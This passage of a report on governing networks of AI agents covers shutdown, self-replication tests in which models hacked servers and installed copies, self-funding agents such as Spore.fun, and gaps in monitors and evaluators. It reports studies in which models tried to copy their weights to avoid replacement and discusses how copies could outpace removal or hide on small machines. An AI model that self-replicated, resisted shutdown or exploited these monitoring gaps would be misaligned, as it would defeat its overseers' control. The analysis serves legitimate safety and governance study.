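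Such a panel would reject most good work. Requiring only a simple majority, as the design does for agents' sensitive actions, would raise the share of good work approved to about 73%. However, if experts are equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions, it would also approve about 27% of the bad ones.

These calculations assume that auditors make their mistakes independently and that no language model is hostile. Models from the same family may well make the same mistakes, so five of them could be little better than one. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend using models from different families.

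In tests on questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, the system was 72.4% accurate, 4% to 18% better than the alternatives, and it still performed well when 20% of the auditors were corrupt. It correctly identified which agent caused a failure 70% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for standard methods. The accuracy figure is useful evidence about checking written reasoning, but it does not show that paid strangers would stop a harmful payment when someone stood to profit from it.

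### Actions and facts outside the system

A protocol can block only the actions that pass through it. If the negotiating agent emails the manufacturer's highest acceptable price to the supplier, no smart contract is involved. The agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project during AISI's tests would not have needed one either. Ruan and Zhang say that AgentCity's guarantees hold only if every economically significant action goes through the blockchain. Even then, AgentCity's checks before a program runs confirm the program's identity but not its purpose.

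Supporters could reply that most agents eventually need money or computing power, so rules on those two resources would reach most agents. This is plausible for an agent that has to pay its own expenses, but much less so for one running on its owner's computer.

A smart contract also can't verify that 400 working motors have arrived. It has to rely on an oracle, a service that brings outside information onto a blockchain. Allen and colleagues stress that an oracle can prove only where information came from. It could prove that a courier's website recorded a delivery, but not that the crates held working motors. ERC-8183's evaluator has the same problem unless someone inspects the contents.

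AgentCity refers disputed work to a panel of people, who can be bribed. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing a majority of the panel would cost 67% to 80% of the project's value, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. That is true only if the briber stands to gain less than the bribe costs. On a $100,000 project, someone who could take the whole sum would still profit by $20,000 to $33,000.

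### Moving to a laxer system

Agents or their owners may leave if the rules are strict. Bitcoin miners moved to other countries after China banned mining in 2021, and software is easier to move than warehouses of machines. A strict blockchain could lose business, just as a marketplace that refuses anonymous agents could, so the blockchain's developers have a reason to keep its rules weak.

Hu and Rong accept this risk but think managing it is easier than chasing anonymous agents, because there are far fewer infrastructure builders and governments can find them. Their argument is strongest for sealed hardware, since few companies can manufacture advanced chips. It is weaker for blockchains, whose software is often free to copy. But a copied blockchain starts without customers, and an agent selling motors has to use a system that buyers already use. A popular system could therefore keep strict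 rules if honest users value them enough to stay.

### Who writes the rules

Built-in rules give power to whoever writes them. Hu and Rong expect chip makers, blockchain developers and certification bodies to gain power that once belonged to regulators, often with less democratic accountability. They set four conditions that such rules must meet.

- **Legitimacy:** The people who make the rules need proper authority to do so. A legislature stands behind the building code that requires a fire exit, but usually nobody comparable stands behind a blockchain's rules.
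- **Contestability:** People must be able to challenge and change the rules, for example through upgrade procedures or expiry dates.
- **Transparency:** Publishing the code is not enough. The designers must also explain in plain language what the rules do and what they sacrifice.
- **Non-domination:** No group may use its control of the infrastructure to exercise arbitrary power over others, whether it consists of designers, wealthy investors or the operators of powerful machines.

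Many blockchain projects let holders of their digital tokens vote on changes. Hu and Rong see this as one possible source of legitimacy but list its failings: wealthy holders have more votes, few people take part, and anyone without tokens has no say. A person harmed by an agent may never have owned a token. Hu and Rong conclude that no existing proposal meets all four conditions.

AgentCity's public rules help with transparency, but its human founders write the basic ones. A companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), describes a wider system that would run on the NetX Foundation's own blockchain and use its own token. The foundation, which employs Ruan and Zhang, could therefore profit if their design were adopted.

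The main attraction of built-in rules is that nobody can switch them off, but this also makes them hard to contest. A protocol that nobody can change will go on enforcing a mistaken rule. Letting a small group change it in an emergency gives that group a kill switch over everyone who uses the system, and users need some protection against its misuse.

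## Whether a network can keep running after an order to stop

People who would build rules into shared infrastructure expect some agents to be out of reach of any shutdown order. People who want a required shutdown capability expect that somebody will nearly always be able to carry one out. They often argue past each other, because "it can't be switched off" can mean four different things:

- Sub-agents keep running because nobody remembered to stop them.
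- Copies of an agent run on machines that the order doesn't reach.
- Agents pay for their own computing, so they don't need an owner who could obey the order.
- Hosting companies, network operators and payment firms couldn't stop the agents even if they all tried together.

A forgotten sub-agent is an ordinary software fault, and it is no evidence that a determined group of companies would fail.

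### Sub-agents that nobody stopped

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about agents that could one day support themselves, describes stopping an ordinary agent as trivial because its owner can end the process or revoke its credentials. This is true of one agent on one machine. In the motor purchase, however, ending the orchestrator's process could leave three sub-agents running with their own harnesses and logins.

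The claim that sub-agents keep running after a stop order rests mostly on this kind of reasoning about how the software works. In the closest case among the 2026 test incidents, OpenAI thought it had shut down a family of research models, then discovered six days later that it had missed a version. That was a whole model version rather than a sub-agent left behind by its orchestrator, but in both cases the people giving the order don't have a complete list of what is running.

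The reasoning is good enough to act on, because a single missing entry in a harness's list of launched agents would cause the fault, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. If a harness loses track of one sub-agent in 200, a firm that stops ten sub-agents has about a 5% chance of leaving at least one running. For a network of 781 agents, the chance is about 98%. A fault that rarely appears in small tests could therefore occur in nearly every shutdown of a large network.

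An orphaned agent of this kind can do little once its firm closes the model account or its credentials expire, though it could still place an order before then. Stand-down drills on networks of realistic size would show how common the problem is, but the Kiteworks survey suggests few firms have run any.

### Copies on other machines

An agent could also keep running after an order to stop if a copy of it were on a computer its owner doesn't control. To make that copy without help, the agent would have to obtain a model's weights, get access to a powerful enough machine, install everything there and keep its access. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, measures simplified versions of these skills. In some tasks, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require or buy computing power from a cloud company.

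The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence undetected. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time, even if nobody was looking for it.

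*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at the research group Palisade Research. The researchers instructed each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model on it. They counted an attempt as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Released or type | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
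|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, but the 81% measures how well Claude installs another developer's model rather than how well it copies itself. Claude and GPT can't reach their own weights, so they copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5. If a Claude agent copied its harness and notes to another machine, Anthropic could still cut the copy off. Only copies of open-weight models could survive an order to a vendor. Using outside data, the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025.

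The targets were also easy. Each server had one simple weakness, no further defences, and a processor powerful enough to run the model. Most computers on the internet lack such a processor, so an agent that broke into one could not run a copy of this size on it.

Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could copy themselves. With Qwen3.5-122B, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each of the four in a different country. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had rented all the machines, given three of them a weakness and arranged for each copy to find its next target. They ended the experiment while the last copy was still working.

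The number of copies can still grow at a 6% success rate. At that rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts, on average, to produce another. Whether it gets that many depends on how many suitable machines are as poorly defended as the test servers and how soon someone removes the copy, neither of which a laboratory test can measure.

All of this evidence concerns what models can do when told to. The AI Security Institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously when it published its report, which covered models released up to October 2025. Two earlier studies cited by Air and colleagues are less reassuring. In one, more than half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Both studies used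 conditions likely to bring out the behaviour, so they don't show how often it would occur in normal use.

Developers have less formal reason than before to measure whether a model can replicate autonomously. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from its thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up a release.

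### How well a copy could hide

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) argues that the covert spread of a current large model would be easy to detect because the model needs so much computing power, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Hu and Rong take nearly the opposite view of smaller models, pointing out that a compressed 27-billion-parameter model can run on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, where no central system for overseeing computing power would detect it.

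Both could be right, since they are discussing different sizes of model. The most capable models are still hard to hide, but smaller models that are easy to hide are becoming more capable. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up about 54 gigabytes. Compressed to four bits, they take up about 14, which is small enough to store on an ordinary laptop. Qwen3.6-27B is this size, and it succeeded in a third of the Palisade attempts that it didn't refuse. However, it ran on a data-centre processor in those tests, and a compressed copy on a desktop would be slower and might well be worse at the task.

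Copies of an AI agent would be harder to remove if they could evolve, because those that survived each attempt to remove them would pass on whatever had helped them survive. Hintze tested this with tiny language models of up to about 1.2 million parameters, each of which produced a program that trained its successor. Later generations inherited errors in the program, much like mutations. Hintze also described the set-up to nine flagship models, and five wrote a program that worked.

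These tiny models can do almost nothing except reproduce. Hintze found that it is still technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching a successor. Copying the weights is far cheaper, but exact copies have no variation for selection to act on. Defenders who can reliably recognise one copy should therefore be able to recognise many of the others, at least until the copies' memories and instructions diverge.

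It is well established that an open model can be copied onto a poorly defended, suitable machine, but not that the copies can keep running when people try to stop them. A better test would give a current open-weight model a set of normally defended machines whose administrators were trying to find and remove it. If copies were still running after a month, there would be much more reason to worry about them. If strong models kept failing such tests, people who rely on an off switch could reasonably treat escaped copies as a minor problem for now.

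### What it takes for an agent to pay its own way

An agent with a copy on a rented machine still needs someone to pay the rent. Qu and colleagues use the term self-sovereign agent for a system that gets the resources it needs to keep running without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels. At the lowest, an agent uses tools but depends on a sponsor for money and accounts. At the second, it covers its own costs. At the third, it can also replace itself with copies, and at the fourth, it can change its own methods as conditions change.

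An agent reaches the second level when, over some period:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Judging by the paper's examples, an agent might earn only slightly more than it costs to run. One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Some recent systems cost about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 a week. An agent with that income and those costs would have about $32 left for everything else. The income and cost figures come from different systems, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

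Freelance work pays better, but in 2025 leading agents succeeded at only 2.5% of the work on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. Newer models probably do better, but Qu and colleagues list other barriers that a higher score wouldn't remove. Small mistakes accumulate over a long job, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory can become worse at things it used to do well. Few tests count earnings and costs together, so an agent can score well on a benchmark while losing money on every task.

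An agent that pays its own way is still easy to stop if it runs in one place. The host can shut it down whatever its bank balance. For this reason Qu and colleagues put the important threshold at the third level, where a group of agents survives if it starts new copies faster than others remove them:

rate of new copies > rate of removal

Suppose a group has 1,000 copies and adds 10% a day. If hosts remove 20% a day, about 40 copies will be left after 30 days. If they remove only 5% a day, there will be about 4,300. Small differences in how quickly hosts remove copies can determine whether the group shrinks or grows.

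This condition assumes that copies are removed a few at a time at a steady rate, which probably overstates the network's chance of surviving. If all 1,000 copies rent machines from the same three companies, those companies could remove them all in an afternoon, so survival depends at least as much on the number of independent hosts as on the number of copies.

### The Spore.fun experiment

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to build agents that support themselves. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed hardware, launched it in December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) read 17,214 of the original agent's social media posts, traced transactions on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

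Each agent began by issuing its own cryptocurrency token, which it promoted on the social network X. It used the money from the token to pay Phala for computing. If the total market value of an agent's tokens reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If it didn't reach that target within a set time, such as 14 days, it was supposed to shut itself down.

The original agent had 13 descendants, with two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all the descendants were gone, but the original agent was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

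The experiment showed that software can raise money, pay its own hosting bill and start new agents without a person approving each step. But people were involved at almost every other point. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure twice because automated traders bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, which left the new agents without funds. The tokens had value only because people wanted to speculate on them, so the agents' income fell when interest in such tokens faded.

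The agents also depended on X to reach those buyers. X limits how many posts an account can make, requires a verified phone number from accounts that post through its developer interface, and can suspend accounts it considers manipulative. Hu and Rong call the agents' independence provisional for this reason. They also report that the developers kept a kill switch they could use to end any agent at will.

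This last detail matters because later papers cite Spore.fun as evidence of agents that nobody can stop. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) describes Spore.fun's agents as running "with no human able to reach in and stop them". Hu is also an author of the earlier study, which is better evidence because it rests on months of observation and interviews with the people who could shut the agents down.

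### Who these agents still need

Besides customers, a self-funding agent needs companies that will sell it hosting and the use of a model. Cryptocurrency helps only with sellers who accept it. Hu and Long point to services that sell the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. These sellers don't know who their customers are, so an order addressed to a customer would achieve nothing, but the sellers can still be ordered to close.

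The agent's creator may also keep some control for financial reasons. Qu and colleagues compare three ways to arrange the money when an agent has offspring. Each agent could have its own wallet, they could all share a wallet with their developer, or each could keep its own and pay the developer a share of the surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer could cut off the agents' funds by withdrawing the money. Regular payments to the developer also give investigators a trail to follow.

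Some agents could lose their owners by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an imagined trading agent that keeps running after its owner dies, because nothing on a blockchain shows whether an owner is dead or asleep. The paper also notes that an agent that runs out of money may only be dormant, since anyone could refill its wallet years later. The paper is speculative design and gives no evidence that either has happened. Reviving a dormant agent is plausible if its program and memory stay in storage, but not if its host deletes the files of customers who stop paying.

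On present evidence, agents can pay some of their own bills for a few months with human help. Stronger evidence could come from audited accounts showing that an agent had covered all its costs for a year with income from customers who weren't buying for the novelty. There would also have to be proof that, before that year began, its developers had given up control of its wallet, their ability to update it and their kill switch.

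### Whether everyone together could stop them

Hu and Rong argue that an agent with sealed hardware, its own money and unchangeable contracts would have no kill switch. Qu and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that shutdown by "any single actor" be practically difficult, so several actors might still succeed together. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, but leave it to future research to establish which of these dangers are realistic.

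No one has yet had to shut down a hostile network of this kind, so both sides argue from other technologies.

The usual example is Tornado Cash, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency to hide where the money came from. It kept running after its co-founder was sentenced to prison. Sanctions reduced its use through their effect on exchanges and other intermediaries, but in November 2024 a US appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't sanction the service's unchangeable smart contracts because nobody owned them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

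An AI agent would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash in one important way. The Tornado Cash contracts are small programs that any computer with a full copy of the Ethereum blockchain can run. A large language model is far too big to run that way, so the agent would depend on particular machines, whose owners could be ordered to shut it down. But Tornado Cash couldn't react when exchanges turned its users away. An agent would be harder to stop in this respect, because it could look for another exchange that would accept them.

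Even a blockchain can change if enough of its users want it to. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Most of the network adopted new software that reversed the theft, but some users objected and kept running the old version, in which the theft still stood. Hu and Fangting cite the episode to show how much effort it took to halt a single contract. It is also evidence that a coalition can halt one, at least when a great deal of its own money is at stake.

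GameOver Zeus is the best precedent for the view that coordinated action would work. It was a botnet, a network of computers that criminals had infected and could control remotely. The infected machines passed instructions to one another, so the police had no central server to seize. In 2014 police forces in several countries worked with security companies to take over those communications and redirect the machines to servers that the criminals didn't control. They did this without arresting the man they accused of running it. The malicious software stayed on the machines until their owners removed it, but the criminals could no longer use it.

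Investigators in 2014 could work out one method and use it on every infected machine, because the machines all ran the same program and communicated in the same way. They might not have that advantage against AI agents, which can communicate through email, shared files or almost any website, and can change channels when one closes. The owners of the infected computers also wanted the software gone, while a host that an agent pays has a reason to keep the agent running. On the other hand, a capable language model needs too much computing power to run unnoticed on an old home computer, as a botnet program can.

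A coalition could probably stop most of a network easily, but the last part would be very hard to stop. Suppose an order covers 10,000 copies of an agent that uses an open-weight model. Three large cloud companies host 9,000 of them, 900 run on machines rented through cryptocurrency markets, and 100 run on private computers. The cloud companies could remove 90% of the copies in a day. Removing the copies on rented machines might take weeks, because the markets include many small suppliers in different countries. The last 100 copies might stay hidden, and if they doubled every week, there would be more than 10,000 again after seven weeks.

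The coalition would then have to keep removing copies indefinitely, as email providers do with spam. It could also make the surviving copies less useful to whoever benefits from them. Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to the outside services that such systems use, with websites delisting an agent, issuers of dollar-backed cryptocurrencies freezing its money, and data services refusing to supply it. They compare this to quarantine. It would work well against an agent that needs to trade, but poorly against one that can do harm with only a private computer and an internet connection.

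Governments could in principle take harsher measures, such as ordering whole data centres to shut down or cutting off parts of the internet. These would also stop hospitals, banks and the people trying to coordinate the response. A copy of an agent on a private machine could resume when the connection came back. A government that saw some advantage in the agents might refuse to take part.

None of the precedents supports the claim that a network of AI agents could survive everyone's efforts to stop it. Today's agents rely on too many identifiable companies to do so. The precedents don't rule it out for future agents that need less computing power, and the claim is difficult to test safely. In a useful exercise, cloud companies, payment firms and blockchain developers would try to remove a harmless test program that volunteers had hidden across many countries. The exercise could measure how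 long each organisation took to act and how many copies were left, although the program wouldn't resist removal as a capable agent might.

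## Whether harm spread over many agents can be caught and traced

Somebody has to notice harm before they can order a stop, and harm is hard to notice when no single agent does anything wrong. Action rules are meant to catch forbidden actions, monitoring is meant to catch agents that behave oddly, and liability requires a principal to hold responsible. But a group of agents can do damage while each stays within its permissions, as a variation on the motor purchase shows.

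### Three payments of $9,000

Suppose the manufacturer lets three sub-agents pay suppliers. Each may pay up to $10,000, and the finance department has set a joint limit of $20,000. Each sub-agent pays $9,000 to a different approved supplier, so together they spend $27,000.

A separate check on each payment compares $9,000 with $10,000 and allows it. The software applies its rule correctly all three times, but the rule ignores what the other agents have spent. The policy function that Kaptein and colleagues describe can take such facts from a shared record. With a shared total, the software would allow a payment only if:

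paid so far + this payment ≤ $20,000

This works when the requests arrive one after another. If all three arrive at once, the software may read the total three times before recording any payment. It then finds zero each time and allows all three.

The solution is to reserve the money before approving the payment. The software checks the total and adds the new amount to it in a single step that no other request can interrupt:

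paid + reserved + this payment ≤ $20,000

The first request reserves $9,000 and the second raises the total to $18,000. The third would raise it to $27,000, so the software rejects it, no matter how close together the requests arrive.

| Check | What the software reads for each payment | Payments allowed | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual limits only | Nothing about other payments | 3 | $27,000 |
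| Shared total, requests one at a time | $0, $9,000, $18,000 | 2 | $18,000 |
| Shared total, requests all at once | $0, $0, $0 | 3 | $27,000 |
| Reservation, requests all at once | $0, $9,000, $18,000 | 2 | $18,000 |

The firm also has to decide when to release a reservation. If the bank declines a payment, the software can release the money immediately. If the bank doesn't answer, the software should keep the reservation, because the payment may have gone through. But an agent that reserves $9,000 and then stalls keeps the other agents from using nearly half the budget.

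Existing products don't necessarily work this way. In the one Kaptein and colleagues describe, updates to the shared record take a little time to reach every running agent. Kaptein and colleagues consider this delay acceptable for most rules but acknowledge that the product may miss violations when many agents act at once.

Wu and colleagues showed that software can handle such collisions: when they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use one grant, only one payment resulted. They also ran 100 trials in which one request used a grant while another revoked it, and every trial ended in a valid state. However, they tested single-use grants held in one program's memory, and a running total shared by several machines is harder to keep consistent.

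### Who could keep the total

Now suppose the three agents belong to three companies that don't fully trust one another but are building a machine together, with a joint budget of $20,000 for motors. Kaptein and colleagues leave this case open because it raises questions of trust, liability and information sharing that their framework doesn't address.

One of the companies could keep the total, but the others would have to trust it not to favour its own agent, and it would learn what they were spending. A bank is a better choice if all three pay from one account that holds $20,000 and has no overdraft. The bank already sees the payments and has to keep the balance correct. It can't help with limits on things other than money, such as how much confidential information the agents may disclose in total.

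A marketplace operator could count every order on its own platform but would miss orders placed elsewhere. A smart contract could hold the budget so that none of the companies controlled it, but anyone could read the payments if the blockchain were public.

The companies could also divide the budget in advance instead of keeping a shared total. Each agent would get about $6,667, and its own company could enforce that limit without telling the others anything. But then no agent could make a $9,000 payment, even if the other two had spent nothing. Letting companies transfer unused allowances would help, but would require some communication.

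In an open environment, a limit on each agent may do little to restrain a person who runs many agents. Reid and colleagues cite research on Moltbook, a social network for agents, which had more than 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human principals that the researchers could establish. If those people ran all the agents, they averaged about 88 each. A spending limit of $10,000 per agent would then let the average person spend about $880,000.

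### Actions missing from the tool call

Even a well-kept total of payments is wrong if it misses some. This can happen when a script makes the payments and the tool call shows only that the script ran. Zheng and colleagues designed their comparison of five enforcement systems around this problem.

The researchers took 38 rules from real coding projects and created five recorded runs for each, 190 in total. For each rule, two runs complied, including one that looked like a violation. The other three broke the rule, one through a direct tool call, one inside a script, and one in a way that the tool call did not reveal. They then replayed each run and let the agent continue for up to five more steps to see whether it would correct itself.

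| System | Violations not corrected, out of 114 | Compliant runs wrongly disrupted, out of 76 | Correct outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that approves each tool call | 70 (61%) | 28 (37%) | 48% |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 76 (67%) | 28 (37%) | 45% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 73 (64%) | 24 (32%) | 49% |
| Operating-system check, refusal without explanation | 87 (76%) | 1 (1%) | 54% |
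| Operating-system check, refusal with explanation | 28 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 76% |

A system that never intervened would have been right about the 76 compliant runs, or 40% of the total, so the three systems that check tool calls did little better than not intervening at all. They performed about as well as the others on direct violations but caught almost no violations that the tool call did not reveal. The operating-system check without explanations detected about as many violations as the full version, but agents usually failed to comply after an unexplained refusal.

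The test probably exaggerates the gap for ordinary work, since two-thirds of its violations were indirect and nobody knows the real proportion. It also tested only one agent at a time. But it shows that a firm can't assume its tool-call records contain everything its agents did.

The system from Zheng and colleagues can also follow data from one agent to another by labeling data from sensitive sources and passing the labels on as the data moves. If the negotiating agent copies the confidential price into a file and the search agent reads that file on the same machine, the label follows. The system could then stop the search agent from sending the price to an outsider, even though neither agent's own record would show the whole sequence.

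The check does not examine what files contain. In another test, on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, it stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe actions that agents took without it. The 28 it missed involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside services such as databases. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

These labels record yes-or-no facts, such as whether a program has read the price file, so they can't add up spending. If the three sub-agents run on three machines, each operating system detects only one ordinary connection to a bank.

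### Evaluators that disagree

Someone also has to judge afterwards whether a piece of work went wrong. Companies often give the transcript to a language model and ask for a verdict. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this practice on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers under a written policy. The study covered 2,160 conversations and compared four evaluators:

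- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the database with a known correct answer
- a language model that reads the transcript
- the same model with the company's policy added
- a simple rule check, which compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one occurred

When the language model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's only 56.2% of the time, and it passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures.

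Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They found 53 in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. In 11 of these, it had made a change the policy prohibited, such as cancelling an ineligible reservation. Im also tried stronger language models on these conversations, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Evaluator | Prohibited changes missed, out of 11 | Wrong decisions caught, out of 53 | Fully correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
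|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |
| Simple rule check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Small language model | 10 | 6 to 9 | 1 |
| Small language model with policy | 11 | 6 to 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |

The small model passed almost everything. Sol did much better without the policy, but with the policy it failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. The rule check caught every prohibited change without using a model, but it missed 29 other wrong decisions. In 25 of those, the task called for a change but the agent got its content or timing wrong. The benchmark's scoring was the most accurate overall, but it needs a complete correct answer for each task, which a working business rarely has.

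None of the four evaluators judged policy compliance better than a rule that always answered "compliant", which would have been right about 69% of the time. The two human labellers also found it difficult, agreeing on 65% of the conversations at first and 74% after discussing their criteria.

The sample of eleven prohibited changes is small, the two labellers were Im and a colleague, and each conversation involved only one agent, running on an older model from 2025. Still, the results suggest which kinds of evaluator would catch the split payments. The rule check would pass all three payments, because each sub-agent was supposed to make one. A language model that read only one sub-agent's transcript would also miss the problem, because each purchase looks sensible on its own. A comparison of final states would catch it if somebody had recorded the joint limit as part of the correct result.

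### Missing records and unreadable ones

A firm that knows something went wrong may still be unable to say which agent was responsible. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to find, or there was no decisive step.

The record a checker reads can have gaps even when the original log is complete. Im also tested safeguards in which a language model checked each proposed database change against an extract containing only the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950, so the checker rejected a legitimate change five times because it could not confirm the status. The safeguards did not significantly reduce prohibited changes. The shortened extracts may partly explain this, although Im confirmed the fault in only two conversations.

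When harm involves agents from several companies, the usual problem is that each company has only its own part of the record. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared system of agent identities and a log that reveals tampering, with each company signing the entries for its own agents. A company then can't change its entries without being detected, although a signed entry can still be false.

Complete records can be very hard to interpret. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. TRUST, an auditing network proposed by Huang and colleagues in 2026, identified the right agent 70% of the time. Finding the faulty step may still be difficult.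 In a 2026 study by Mohammadi, cited by Im, language models found only 45% of the defects in runs that ended with a correct answer.

An engineer could use a tool with 70% accuracy to decide which agent to examine first. But it would be a poor basis for confiscating deposits or assigning legal blame, because about three in ten accusations would name the wrong agent.

### Harm with no decisive step

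Better records don't help assign blame when several steps were each decisive. Zhang and colleagues call a step decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they choose the earliest one if there are several. In the motor purchase, removing any one of the three payments would bring the total down to $18,000, so all three are decisive. Choosing the earliest would blame the sub-agent that paid before the others had spent anything.

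A fourth payment of $9,000 would bring the total to $36,000. Removing any one payment would leave $27,000, which is still over the limit, so none of the four is decisive. Even with a perfect log, the test would find no culprit. Reid and colleagues conclude that people can attribute this kind of harm only to the participating agents as a group.

Markets produced similar harm before language-model agents existed. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. It found that profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit way to communicate, but each could have learned from the others' prices that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. Trading programs also contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily erased about $1 trillion from the value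 of US shares.

An observer who sees the whole market has a better chance of catching collusion between agents. A marketplace operator could look for sellers whose prices repeatedly rise together and suspend their agents from trading. But motor sellers also raise prices together when copper becomes more expensive, so the operator would need to compare prices with costs before treating the pattern as collusion. And if harmful coordination is rare, most alarms could be false.

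### What is possible in each tier

Under singular governance, the manufacturer can enforce a joint limit and require every agent to log its actions under its own identity. The main obstacle is practical. If the firm runs several orchestration platforms, they must all reserve money from the same total. The firm can also combine tool-call records with operating-system records to fill some of the gaps in each.

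Under federated governance, the marketplace can do some of this for everyone who joins. Reid and colleagues suggest that its terms should require companies to share monitoring data and report incidents, so that the operator can look for patterns no participant could see alone. A clearance period would also make a joint limit easier to enforce. If payments become final only after an hour, the operator has time to add them up and cancel the one that takes the total over the limit, even if all three were approved at once. These measures don't cover deals the agents make outside the marketplace.

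In an open environment, the manufacturer can limit its own losses but can't see the total harm. It can cap how much its agents spend with any one counterparty, keep signed records of its side of each deal, and prefer agents with verifiable identities. But if a hundred unknown agents drive up the price of motors, the manufacturer may notice only that motors have become expensive. Nobody has the authority to make the other agents share their records, and many may have no identity to attach a record to.

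### The cost of seeing everything

A shared audit trail can expose the information it is meant to protect because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, it contains the sensitive data that agents handled. They suggest giving auditors broad access to basic facts about each decision but restricting the underlying content to people investigating an incident.

Catching a joint overspend takes less information than tracing its cause. The bank needs only the amounts to enforce the $20,000 limit. An investigator trying to find out why the companies exceeded it may need their instructions, messages and negotiating limits. The companies could therefore share amounts continuously and release the rest only after an incident, perhaps to an independent investigator. Price data should go to the marketplace operator, not rival sellers, whose agents could use it to match one another's prices more closely.

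Reserving money also takes time. If each reservation takes 50 milliseconds and the system handles them one at a time, it can approve at most 20 payments a second. This is plenty for buying motors but far too slow for a large payment network. Giving each agent an allowance in advance removes most of the waiting, but some of the budget may then go unused.

A shared total also creates a new point of failure. If the system that keeps it goes down, the companies must either stop all purchases or let agents spend without a joint limit. A system that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. Whoever controls the system could block a competitor's payments or approve their own. Backup copies protect against breakdowns, but they have to agree on the total before approving anything, which adds delay.

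### Agreeing on responsibility beforehand

Companies can avoid some of these costs by deciding in advance who will pay for joint harm. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability beforehand to particular roles, such as a system's owner or the person with authority to approve its actions, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor. The manufacturer could make one finance manager responsible for the joint limit, whichever sub-agent made the last payment. That manager would have a reason to insist on reservations.

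The three companies with a joint budget could agree to split any overspend equally. Each would owe about $2,333 of the $7,000, and nobody would need to reconstruct the order of the payments. They would still need to agree on the total, which the bank could supply without seeing anyone's messages.

But equal shares can encourage carelessness. If one company gains $3,000 from a purchase that costs the group $7,000, it comes out ahead after paying its $2,333 share. Making every company liable for the full amount would remove this incentive, but a small company might refuse to join if it could end up paying for a larger partner's mistakes. A compromise is to charge a company the full cost when the records clearly show that it broke a rule, and divide the cost otherwise.

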